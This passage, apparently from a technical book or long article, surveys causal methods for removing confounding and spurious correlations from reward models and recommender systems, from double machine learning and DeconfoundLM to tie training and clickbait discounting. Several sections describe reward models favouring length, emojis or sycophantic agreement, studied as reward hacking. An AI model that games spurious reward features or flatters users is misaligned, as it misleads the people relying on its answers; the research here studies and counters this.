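If the log records a confounder such as price, engineers can remove its influence from both the response and the wording. Double machine learning does this with two prediction models. Suppose that

$$Y=\tau W+g(C)+\varepsilon$$

where $W$ is the wording, $\tau$ its effect, $C$ the recorded confounders and $g$ any function of them. The procedure, known as partialling out, has three steps:

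1. Predict the response from the confounders alone, which gives $E[Y\mid C]$.
2. Predict the wording from the confounders alone, which gives $E[W\mid C]$.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and fit a line to what is left of the response against what is left of the wording.

Since $E[Y\mid C]=\tau E[W\mid C]+g(C)$, the subtraction gives

$$Y-E[Y\mid C]=\tau\,\big(W-E[W\mid C]\big)+\varepsilon$$

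and the confounders' contribution drops out. Among cheap Airbnb listings, 80% of titles contain "affordable", so what is left of the wording is 0.2 for titles with the word and −0.8 for those without. What is left of the bookings averages zero for both, and the same is true of expensive listings, so the line is flat and the word gets no credit.

Analysts fit the prediction models on one part of the data and do the subtraction on another, so that overfitting doesn't distort the result. Modest errors in the two models have a limited effect because, as in doubly robust estimation, the main error they cause in the result is a product of the two models' errors.

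Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, apply the method to text. They wanted to know which instructions make a language model answer better, but instructions that people had tried on easy questions looked better than they were. The researchers turned questions and instructions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and partialled out the questions. They used the resulting causal reward model to search for better instructions for mathematics, charts and data analysis. When they replaced only this model with an ordinary predictive one, the results were substantially worse, especially on hard questions. The causal model improved with more data, while the predictive ones fluctuated or declined.

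This task is easier than correcting a click log, because a question's difficulty depends largely on its text, which the researchers had in full, while a click log leaves out much of what affects a reader.

### Instruments for what the log leaves out

An instrumental variable can sometimes deal with a confounder that nobody recorded. It has to change the wording, be unrelated to the confounder, and affect the response only through the wording. Let $U$ be the unrecorded confounder, so that $Y=a+\tau W+\gamma U+\varepsilon$, and let $Z$ be the instrument. Because $Z$ is unrelated to $U$ and $\varepsilon$,

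$$\tau=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,W)}$$

Suppose Airbnb suggests the word "riverside" to a random half of the hosts who live near a river. Of the hosts who get the suggestion, 50% use the word in their titles, compared with 20% of the other hosts. Listings in the first group get 10.3 bookings per 100 views, and listings in the second get 10. The suggestion added 0.3 bookings per 100 views by changing 30% of the titles, so the word itself adds 0.3/0.3 = 1 booking per 100 views.

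The estimate would be wrong if the suggestion also prompted hosts to add photos of the river. If few hosts followed the suggestion, the denominator would be close to zero and the estimate very noisy. Testing one suggestion also gives the effect of only one word, but a text generator chooses every word.

### DeconfoundLM

Loghmani's method, DeconfoundLM, is designed for text generators. It assumes that each response is the sum of a part from the text and other features, a part from the confounders, and noise. It estimates the confounders' part, subtracts it from each logged response, and trains the reward model on the remainder. Some earlier methods instead require the reward model to ignore the confounder. Loghmani objects that a confounder such as price does affect bookings, so a firm should account for it instead of assuming it has no effect.

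Loghmani could not test the correction on the forum votes or Upworthy's clicks, because nobody knows how much of the effect of weekday or month is pure confounding. The test instead used real sports headlines with an invented response:

$$y=s+0.1\,p+\nu$$

Here $s$ is how positive the headline is (a stand-in for quality), $p$ is the topic's popularity, and $\nu$ is noise. The aim was to train a small language model to write more positive headlines without popularity distorting the training.

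In the first version, popularity is 1 for headlines that mention a West Coast team, 2 for a team from the centre of the country and 3 for an East Coast team, plus noise. Loghmani calls this orthogonal confounding because popularity is unrelated to sentiment. In the second version, called entangled confounding, popularity also falls by 10.5 for each point of sentiment. Each trained model wrote 3,000 headlines, and the table shows averages over five runs.

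| What the reward model learned from | Sentiment, orthogonal | East Coast mentions, orthogonal | Sentiment, entangled | East Coast mentions, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response alone | 0.727 | 1,190 | 0.493 | 1,119 |
| The response, with popularity as an extra input | 0.822 | 499 | 0.521 | 808 |
| The response corrected by DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 531 | 0.850 | 490 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 466 | 0.881 | 466 |

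Before reinforcement learning, the model's headlines had an average sentiment of 0.476 and mentioned East Coast teams 613 times. In the orthogonal version, training on the response alone made headlines more positive but nearly doubled those mentions. DeconfoundLM avoided that increase in mentions, but so did simply giving the reward model the popularity figure. The two methods differed in sentiment by 0.02, well within the margin of error.

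DeconfoundLM's advantage is much larger in the entangled version. But substituting the formula for popularity into the response, with $R$ for the team's regional score and $\varepsilon$ for the noise in popularity, gives

$$y=s+0.1\,(R-10.5\,s+\varepsilon)+\nu=-0.05\,s+0.1\,R+0.1\,\varepsilon+\nu$$

The benefit of positive sentiment has disappeared, and more positive headlines are now associated with a slightly lower response. Whether it is correct to restore the benefit, as DeconfoundLM does, depends on why sad headlines are correlated with popularity.

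Sad events, such as the death of a player, may attract more readers and also lead editors to write sad headlines. Popularity is then a confounder. Rewriting the headline doesn't change the event, so moving sentiment from 0.476 to 0.850 would raise the response by 0.37.

The other possibility is that sad wording itself makes a story popular, perhaps because readers share it. Popularity is then a result of the headline, and subtracting it removes part of the effect the firm wants to measure. The same change in sentiment would lower the response by about 0.02, and the model trained on the response alone would have been right not to make headlines more positive.

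Loghmani's explanation, that sad events may draw a larger audience, fits the first possibility. The simulation's formula, read literally, fits the second, because it calculates popularity from the headline's sentiment. A log would look the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires knowing how the site works. A reasonable rule is to adjust for things settled before anyone wrote the text, such as the price or the event, and not for things the text can change, such as the number of shares.

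The simulation also doesn't show that an instrument is needed. Loghmani used an unspecified instrument to estimate the effect of popularity, but the simulation records popularity, and nothing hidden affects both popularity and the response. An ordinary regression on sentiment and popularity would therefore recover the correct weights of 1 and 0.1, even in the entangled version. Adding popularity as an input probably worked poorly because of how that reward model learned. A simulation with a hidden confounder would be a harder test.

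### Problems that correction leaves

Weighting, doubly robust estimation and partialling out all fail if something unrecorded affects both the item and the response. For example, Airbnb hosts who take good photos may also write good titles. If the log contains no measure of photo quality, the estimated effect of the titles will include some of the effect of the photos. An experiment or a valid instrument can prevent this, but neither is always available.

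Text is also much harder to adjust for than price or position because it varies in many ways at once. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, so in a log of 10,000 titles almost every one could be unique, leaving almost no overlap. Researchers can reduce the text to a few dimensions, as Chen and colleagues did, but whatever they leave out can become an unrecorded confounder. Loghmani calls removing all confounding from text an open challenge.

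Even a perfect correction estimates only what causes the response. Item B got 20 clicks in 100 showings because most readers never noticed it, and its weighted score of 0.50 correctly predicts 50 clicks per 100 showings at the top of the page. If B is a misleading headline that disappoints everyone who clicks it, moving it to the top because of that score raises the number of disappointed readers from 20 to 50.

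## Training reward models to ignore correlates

Weighting and adjustment need a record of what influenced each response, such as an item's position or price. Researchers have also tried to train reward models to ignore misleading features, either by adding training pairs in which such a feature doesn't predict which response is preferred or by adding a penalty to the loss. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from judgements by annotators or language models, or from correlations that researchers added deliberately, rather than from clicks or ratings in a live product.

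### When preferences support causal claims

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out when recorded preferences show what people would prefer if someone changed the answers. Let $L(x;y,y')$ be 1 if a person would prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$, and 0 if not. Everyone has such a preference for every possible pair, but the data contain it only for the pairs they saw. The recorded average equals the average over everyone,

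$$E[L(x;y,y')]=E[L\mid X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y']$$

if three assumptions hold:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make if given that prompt and those answers.
- Unconfoundedness: who judges a pair has nothing to do with which pair it is.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Positivity, the overlap that weighting also needs, doesn't hold for whole texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about features. They assume that a limited set of features, such as accuracy and tone, captures everything in the text that affects the preference, and that every combination of those features can occur in the data. A model can then score a new answer using old answers with the same features.

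Chatbot users usually write their own prompts and then judge the answers, so the same traits can affect both which answers they see and which they prefer. This violates unconfoundedness. For example, medical experts ask about rare conditions, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained on their choices may then score jargon highly even when the person asking is a patient. Assigning prompts to judges at random would prevent this. Another problem is that some features usually occur together. Complete answers are seldom short, for instance, so the data contain few examples that show how much people value completeness apart from length.

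Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of correlated features using UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers that AI has scored for truthfulness, instruction-following and other qualities. They generated preferences from a weighted sum of truthfulness (¼) and instruction-following (¾), and varied the correlation between the two in training. With no correlation in training, the reward model was right on 69.3% of new pairs like those it was trained on and 64.5% of pairs where the correlation was negative. With a training correlation of 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%. The gap grew from about 5 points to 10, even though both features determined the preference. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

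Their other test used HH-RLHF, a data set from the AI company Anthropic in which some conversations are judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers filled in the missing judgements with synthetic labels so they could vary how often a judge's aim matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, all three of their reward models scored just under 55% on mismatched examples, where guessing would score 50%. Adding mismatched examples to the training data helped all three. The best model was trained with a penalty for encoding the judge's aim in its internal representation of the text. Applying this penalty requires a record of each judge's aim, which product logs seldom contain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users for their reasons, and they have more confidence in deliberately varying the answers people see than in changing the model's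 design.

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

If the data lack some combinations of features, a language model can write them. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe a method called Crome, developed mainly at Google DeepMind. It starts from ordinary preference pairs:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. This list is the causal rubric.
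2. The language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one attribute, changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the winner of a new pair.
3. The researchers attach an unrelated question to two existing answers. Neither answer is any use now, so they label the pair a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and train on them together with the original pairs.

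If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores in a tie, the loss for that pair is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A difference of 2 in either direction raises it to 1.13.

The training data includes tied pairs because a rewriting model changes more than one attribute. If it makes an answer clearer, it may also make it longer, and a reward model trained on the result could learn to reward length. When the same two answers appear under an unrelated question, they still differ in length but clarity no longer matters. They are labelled a tie, so the loss penalises the reward model for scoring the longer one higher.

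Srivastava and colleagues also made ties by rewriting answers. One method paraphrased an answer, which sometimes changed its content. Another rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style, but the match was imperfect. Training with any kind of tie worked better than training with none. Ties using unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and the rewritten losing answers worked best on reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of its examples without changing their meaning.

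Training on ties between answers to unrelated questions may not remove a bias towards length, because a flexible reward model could give every irrelevant answer the same low score and still prefer longer answers among the relevant ones. This training is also unlikely to reduce sycophancy. An answer that flatters one user's opinion neither agrees nor disagrees with anything in an unrelated question, so the tied answers don't differ in agreement and training has nothing to penalise.

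Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. In this setting, attributes are either present or absent, quality depends on only a few of the causal attributes and their pairings, and each rewrite flips exactly one causal attribute. With 10 causal attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 would roughly double the number of rewritten examples needed to keep the sampling part of the error the same. The proof also assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, but making an answer clearer can also make it longer.

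Their experiments used *RRM* (2024) as the comparison, an earlier method that tries to separate signals that depend on the question from "context-free artifacts" such as length. It adds comparisons that use answers to other questions, but doesn't rewrite any answers. The table shows how often each reward model picked the better answer on RewardBench. Each model was built on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and trained to compare answers in pairs.

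| Type of question | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Harder chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Srivastava and colleagues tested six combinations of base model and training method. Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points above RRM's, but it did worse than RRM on the harder chat questions in three of the six. On reWordBench, Crome lost 19.8% of its accuracy and RRM lost 21.5%, so most of Crome's lead there came from already being more accurate. When each reward model chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice above the ordinary reward model's 45% of the time and below it 22% of the time.

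AI generated the original UltraFeedback preferences, the rubrics and the new pairs, so these results show little about what users respond to. The rubric also changes what "causal" means. Flattery may cause people to press thumbs-up, but a rubric about accuracy and relevance leaves it out, so Crome would treat it as spurious. That could reduce sycophancy, but the improvement would come from the language model's criteria for a good answer.

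### Ties with random winners

In tie training, Moya and colleagues add pairs of equally good responses to the DPO data and pick each winner at random. This needs no special loss, and on average a random winner gives the same loss as Crome's tie label. If the model scores one response 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13 when that response wins and 2.13 when it loses, so training reduces the difference.

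The formula for two features, accuracy and length, shows how much this helps. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data and $v_{\text{tie}}$ the average squared difference in length within the ties. As before, $m_s$ is the winners' average lead in length among ordinary pairs, and $v_s$ is the average squared difference in length. If differences in accuracy and length are uncorrelated, the weight on length becomes

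$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\alpha\,m_s}{\alpha\,v_s+(1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{tie}}}$$

Ties are pairs in which both responses are equally accurate. They add nothing to the numerator of the weight on length, because the longer response wins half the time, but they do add to the denominator. If a quarter of the pairs are ties with the usual differences in length, the weight on length falls by a quarter. If the squared length differences in the ties are five times the usual size, it falls by five-eighths. The weight on accuracy stays the same because the responses in a tie don't differ in accuracy.

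Moya and colleagues prove a general version for small differences in score, under an extra regularity condition. If there is one spurious feature, adding ties can't increase the harm caused by a change in that feature's relation to quality. If there are several, the theorem guarantees only that the harm stays below the worst that a change of the same size could cause without ties, so a particular change could still do more harm with ties than without them.

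They then added ties to their hotel test, which used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality that differed as much as possible in the irrelevant details.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

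Ties between hotels that differed less in the irrelevant details raised accuracy on the reversed pairs to only 77%. Both sets of ties were the same size, so the amount of extra data can't explain why the ties with larger differences worked better. With ties, the model did better on reversed pairs than on uncorrelated ones, which suggests that the two tests were not equally hard. In the similar test with a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation rose from about 25% to 70% when a quarter of the pairs were ties, but only with a large training set.

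### Who decides that two answers are equal

Moya and colleagues could find equally good hotels because they had the formula that defined a good hotel. With real answers, a person has to judge whether two are equally good, and that person may have the bias that training is meant to remove.

Suppose a judge values an answer at $q+b\,l$, where $q$ is its true quality, $l$ its length and $b$ the judge's bias towards length. If the judge calls two answers equal, their difference in quality must be $\Delta q=-b\,\Delta l$, so the longer one is actually worse. A model that puts weight $\theta_c$ on quality and $\theta_s$ on length scores the two answers apart by

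$$\theta_c\,\Delta q+\theta_s\,\Delta l=(\theta_s-b\,\theta_c)\,\Delta l$$

Random labels push this difference towards zero, and it is zero when $\theta_s=b\,\theta_c$. The model then gives length the same weight as the judge does. Ties can therefore remove only the weight on length that exceeds the judge's own bias.

This still helps if the judge is more careful than the people whose responses are in the log. An expert who spends an hour checking two answers can identify ties that reduce the weight on features that impress a user for ten seconds. The expert's ordinary preferences would also help, but the better answer in those pairs may still tend to be the longer one. Giving tied pairs random labels breaks the link between length and the label. Ties also reduce the weight on features that nobody has thought to name, as long as the tied answers differ in them.

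A firm that has only clicks can't use this method against clickbait. Two headlines may get equal clicks because one has misleading wording on a dull story and the other has plain wording on a good one. Training on them as equals, when only their clicks are equal, would teach the model that misleading wording can make up for a dull story.

A large pool of ties also makes training more expensive. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore choose the ties that should have the most effect. If a model trained on ordinary pairs scores the two responses $m$ points apart, the strength of a tie's push on the model is proportional to

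$$\tfrac12\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)$$

which is zero when the model is already indifferent. A tie with a gap of 4 pushes nearly ten times as hard as one with a gap of 0.2. The simpler of their two rules picks the ties with the largest gaps. They prove that this gives the greatest expected reduction in reliance on spurious features, among rules that use only the gaps, if the differences within ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as the ordinary pairs and the ties have only a small total weight in training. The other rule also estimates how the rest of the model would adjust to each tie, which takes much more computation.

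They tested both rules on the hotels and on pairs of chatbot replies, one safe and one unsafe, with different numbers of an emoji added. The safe reply usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties, choosing those with the largest gaps gave 92.1% accuracy on reversed hotel pairs, while choosing at random gave 74.6%. On the emoji pairs, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The simpler rule did about as well as the other on hotels and better on emojis.

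The researchers made these ties by changing only features they knew to be irrelevant. If people had judged which pairs were tied, some pairs would contain one answer that was actually better. A good model would score those two answers far apart, so choosing the pairs with the largest score gaps could select the mislabeled ones.

### Penalising dependence on a named feature

When engineers suspect a particular feature, they can penalise a reward model for depending on it. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe an ideal called counterfactual invariance, which means that an answer's score would stay the same if only the nuisance feature changed. Checking this directly would require, for example, a 50-word version of a 100-word answer that was otherwise identical. They instead aim for scores that are statistically independent of the feature, which they can measure.

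They sort answers into bins by the feature, such as length, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m,P_{m'}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(\phi)$ is the usual reward-model loss, $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares two distributions through the averages of many functions of the score and takes the largest gap. It is close to zero when the distributions are alike. One version of the method compares all answers across the bins. A conditional version compares preferred answers with preferred answers and rejected ones with rejected ones.

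Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary for invariance under their causal model but doesn't guarantee it. A reward model could favour long answers on one topic and short ones on another, and the two effects could cancel in the overall distribution. The method can also penalize an accurate reward model. If 80% of long answers are right but only 40% of short ones are, a reward model that gives one point to every right answer and none to the others will score long answers higher on average. It can satisfy the penalty only by becoming less accurate. The conditional version reduces this problem because it compares answers that people judged alike.

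To test the method on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. After ordinary training, 92.7% of test prompts produced the phrase in all 50 sampled replies. The penalty across all answers reduced that share to 62.6%, and the conditional version reduced it to 19.8%. But in these prompts the user had suggested the correct answer and said they weren't sure, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a planted phrase, but it doesn't test whether a model stops agreeing with users who are wrong.

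They also filtered real reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as food in restaurant reviews on Yelp or music in film reviews on IMDB. Models then classified reviews as positive or negative. The table averages the results for three concepts on each site. Bias measures how far mentioning the concept shifts the classification in either direction, and accuracy covers only reviews that mention it.

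| Training | Bias, Yelp | Accuracy, Yelp | Bias, IMDB | Accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.9 | 70% | 18.2 | 74% |
| Penalty across all answers | 3.8 | 98% | 11.7 | 88% |
| Conditional penalty | 0.6 | 99% | 6.2 | 58% |

The conditional penalty removed the most bias on both sites. It raised accuracy on Yelp but lowered it by 16 points on IMDB, and Wang and colleagues leave explaining the difference to future work. An engineer would therefore have to test both versions on each new task.

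Another test used annotators' preferences without a planted correlation. They took HH-RLHF conversations that mentioned characteristics such as age, race or gender and penalised dependence on them. They measured how much these characteristics affected the trained model's answers to questions such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect was 0.121 after ordinary training and 0.058 with the penalty applied across all answers. The quality of the model's other answers hardly changed.

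*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) takes a related approach, separating a reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts. In tests on mathematical problems and sycophancy, the model's scores depended much less on length and agreement than the scores of strong alternatives did. Meta's cruder filter for its character chatbots drops pairs that differ too much in length or emojis. It requires no causal model, but it also drops pairs in which the longer reply really was better.

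### From planted correlations to real logs

Tests with planted correlations may exaggerate how much these methods would help in practice, because a correlation in the training data doesn't always do harm. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted patterns in either 10% or 90% of training examples, such as a date in every correct answer to questions about a document. They trained 162 models with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or KTO, another preference-based method. Accuracy was often lower with the pattern in 90% of examples than in 10%, but sometimes it was the same or slightly higher. Supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the document questions, with about 40–48% correct against 30–34% for DPO and KTO, but did worse than both on arithmetic problems. A remedy that works on one planted pattern with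 one training method may therefore do little for other patterns or training methods.

None of the studies of rubrics, ties or named features trained on people's reactions to items that a product had chosen to show them. Zhao and colleagues did, using records from Yelp, the film site MovieLens and the book site Book-Crossing. Their method, CausalDPO, is for language models that recommend products, and it doesn't need anyone to name the confounder:

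1. The language model turns each training example, with the user's history and the chosen and rejected items, into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar examples. The groups stand in for unrecorded environments, such as a season or a period when some items were heavily promoted.
3. Each example gets a probability of belonging to each group, which is higher the closer it is to the group's centre.
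4. Training minimises the DPO loss plus an MMD penalty on differences between the groups in how the model scores the chosen items.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, as the penalty approaches zero, the model behaves the same way in all the groups. This removes confounding only if the groups correspond to the real confounders. In their plots, the groups roughly matched item popularity on Yelp and time periods on MovieLens. But a clustering algorithm could just as well separate horror fans from families with small children, and penalizing differences between those groups would suppress real differences in taste.

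The tests of CausalDPO used data that differed from the training data in item popularity on Yelp, in time period on MovieLens, and in which items users had been exposed to on Book-Crossing. The table shows how often the model's top ten recommendations included the item the user went on to choose.

| Data | Best of eight other methods | CausalDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1.02% | 1.53% |
| MovieLens | 0.55% | 0.61% |
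| Book-Crossing | 0.59% | 0.64% |

Across four measures of this kind, CausalDPO beat the best alternative by an average of 22% on Yelp, 16% on MovieLens and 13% on Book-Crossing. The absolute gains were small, at most about five more hits per 1,000 users in the top ten. CausalDPO took about 20% longer than DPO for each pass through the Book-Crossing training data. When the test data resembled the training data, CausalDPO remained competitive, though SASRec, a conventional recommender without a language model, did well on sparse data such as Book-Crossing.

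Zhao and colleagues tested the model offline, by measuring how well it predicted real users' recorded choices. For Book-Crossing, they had to construct a version of the data in which users had supposedly been exposed to everything. Only an A/B test could show whether people would choose more of what CausalDPO recommends.

Even then, the method would not stop the model from rewarding clickbait. If misleading wording raises clicks in every season, for popular and obscure items alike, the model rewards it equally in every group, so the penalty does not reduce that reward.

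## Choosing responses closer to what users want

Misleading wording can cause more clicks, so the remedy for clickbait is to change the metric. Researchers have tried discounting the clicks that a title alone attracts and inferring from several responses whether a user valued an item. Platforms also ask users directly and track who keeps returning.

### Discounting the title

Most people leave no rating after a click, so Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Clicks can be Cheating*, tried to reduce clickbait using clicks alone. They separate what a user sees before clicking, such as a title, from what they see afterwards, such as the video. An ordinary recommender merges both into one description of the item and predicts clicks from that. Wang and colleagues' causal graph adds a direct path from the title to the click, because people sometimes click for the title alone.

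Their model gives each item a score $m$ based on all its features and a score $e$ based only on what the user sees before clicking. It multiplies them to predict clicks, as $m\,\sigma(e)$. When ranking, it estimates how the item would score on its title alone by replacing $m$ with $c$, the user's average $m$ over all items. It then subtracts that estimate:

$$m\,\sigma(e)-c\,\sigma(e)=(m-c)\,\sigma(e)$$

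Suppose $c$ is 2. A disappointing video with a catchy title has $m=2.2$ and $\sigma(e)=0.9$, and a better video with a dull title has $m=3$ and $\sigma(e)=0.6$. The predicted click scores are 1.98 and 1.8, so the disappointing video ranks first. After the subtraction, the scores are 0.18 and 0.6, so the better video ranks first. The method doesn't penalise every catchy title. If the better video had the catchy title, its corrected score would rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

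The tests used about 1.5 million clicks from TikTok and 1.4 million from Adressa, a news dataset. Wang and colleagues counted a TikTok click as satisfying if the user then gave a thumbs-up, saved the video as a favourite or finished it. They counted a news click as satisfying if the reader stayed for more than 30 seconds. By these standards, 39% of the TikTok clicks and 69% of the news clicks were satisfying. The table shows how many of the satisfying items held out for testing reached a user's top 20 recommendations.

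| Training | TikTok | Adressa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on clicks | 6.35% | 16.12% |
| Without the caption, title or description | 6.28% | 15.73% |
| Only on satisfying clicks | 5.20% | 16.11% |
| With the direct path, but no subtraction | 6.65% | 16.98% |
| With the direct path and the subtraction | 6.83% | 17.12% |

Training only on satisfying clicks did badly on TikTok, probably because it discarded most of the data. The full method did best, but the subtraction accounts for only about three-eighths of its gain on TikTok and one-seventh on Adressa. The rest came from giving the model a direct path from title to click.

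The method also has to learn about content from clicks people made before seeing it. This can work if people click more often on the kinds of items they end up liking. But a poor video in someone's favourite genre could still get a high $m$.

These tests were offline, but *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System* (Blahut, Koupil and colleagues, 2025) reports A/B tests of four other methods at Seznam.cz, a Czech platform with millions of daily users. All four use a classifier trained on annotated titles to score how much a title resembles clickbait.

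| Method | Heavy clickbait shown | Clicks | Time spent | Share of clicks followed by an immediate exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the ranking scores of clickbait items | −77.9% | −2.9% | −1.5% | −3.3% |
| Learn the effect of clickbait in a side network, then switch it off | −12.1% | −0.6% | +0.8% | −0.3% |
| Penalise clickbait in the training loss | −81.4% | −14.7% | +2.2% | −13.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with a clickbait penalty | −43.5% | −14.6% | −3.2% | −6.1% |

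The side network is closest to Wang and colleagues' method, and it removed the least clickbait. Blahut and colleagues preferred lowering the scores, which removed most of the heavy clickbait while losing few clicks. They report no margins of error, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. They also found that some titles classified as clickbait led to articles that held readers' interest, so penalizing such titles can hide articles people would have liked.

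### Inferring value from several responses

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable $V$ that affects everything a user does with an item. They applied the idea to three days of Twitter notifications, which users could open, like, reply to or dismiss by pressing "See less often". Few people press that button, but its meaning is fairly clear. Milli and colleagues call it the anchor and assume that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

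A simplified version shows how the anchor gives meaning to the other responses. Let $g$ be the chance that a user presses the button on a notification they don't value, and suppose nothing else affects whether they press it. Among notifications that received some response $b$, such as a reply,

$$P(\text{press}\mid b)=g\,\big[1-P(V=1\mid b)\big]\quad\text{so}\quad P(V=1\mid b)=1-\frac{P(\text{press}\mid b)}{g}$$

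Milli and colleagues assume that users value half of all notifications. If users press the button on 1% of all notifications, $g$ must then be 2%. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, they value 90% of those notifications.

People often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. A model that ignored this gave the absurd result that most responses, including clicking and watching a video, made it less likely that the user valued the notification. When Milli and colleagues allowed opening and clicking to affect use of the button for requesting fewer notifications, the estimated probability that the user valued the notification was 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video and 93% after a reply.

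The full model makes three assumptions about the anchor. Whether someone presses the button must depend on value, whatever else they have done. Pressing it must not affect the other responses. Once someone has pressed it, whether they opened the notification first must give no further information about its value. To estimate how often people open notifications they value, Milli and colleagues also used notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that users valued none of them. They describe this step as a rough heuristic.

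The 93% for replies shows how much the estimates depend on the anchor. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes reply in anger, but their method counts an angry reply as evidence of value unless people who write one also tend to press the button. They checked only whether the estimates looked plausible, and suggested comparing them with survey answers. They deliberately reported no engagement figures, because a measure of value that differs from engagement shouldn't be judged by it.

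### Why longer sessions can mean happier or unhappier users

Using an anchor assumes that at least one response reflects what users really want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how misleading the other responses can be. It compares a platform to a host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take the bowl away.

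In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and the user's welfare is what the thoughtful side gets. Each item is worth $v$ on average to the thoughtful side, and the time it takes would be worth $w$ elsewhere. After each item, the thoughtful side wants to continue with probability $q$, so it wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average. But each item also has a probability $p$ of making the impulsive side go on to the next one, whatever the thoughtful side wants. This adds an average of $p/(1-p)$ unwanted items, each of which costs $w$. The expected session length $T$ and benefit $S$ are therefore

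$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{v-w}{1-q}-\frac{p\,w}{1-p}$$

The thoughtful side decides whether to visit at all, and does so only if $S$ is positive.

With $v=1.5$, $w=1$, $q=0.8$ and $p=0$, a session lasts five items and is worth 2.5. If the platform raises $q$ to 5/6 by finding content that interests people for longer, sessions grow to six items and their worth rises to 3. If it instead raises $p$ to 0.5 by finding content that is harder to stop watching, sessions also grow to six items, but their worth falls to 1.5. An A/B test of average session length would show the same gain in both cases.

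If the platform can change only $p$, making sessions as long as possible reduces the benefit to zero. In the example, this happens at $p\approx0.71$, when sessions last 7.5 items. Engagement rises steadily up to that point, and any further increase in $p$ makes the user quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat every appeal to impulse as harmful, since the same content may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Session lengths alone aren't enough to tell which kind of content the platform has found, so it needs other evidence, such as what users say or whether they return.

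### What platforms report about surveys and quality ratings

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on the seven-platform workshop that the Twitter audit cites. Five of the seven platforms already surveyed users about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Platforms choose respondents at random, so the most active users don't dominate the answers as they do likes and replies.

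Because answers are scarce, platforms such as YouTube train models to predict them. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explain only around 4% of the variation. Re-ranking by stated preference was easier in the Twitter audit because every participant had rated every tweet.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. Asking users whether a post makes them angry can get quite different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once used options that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A question chosen this way may reflect what the company already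 wanted to demote.

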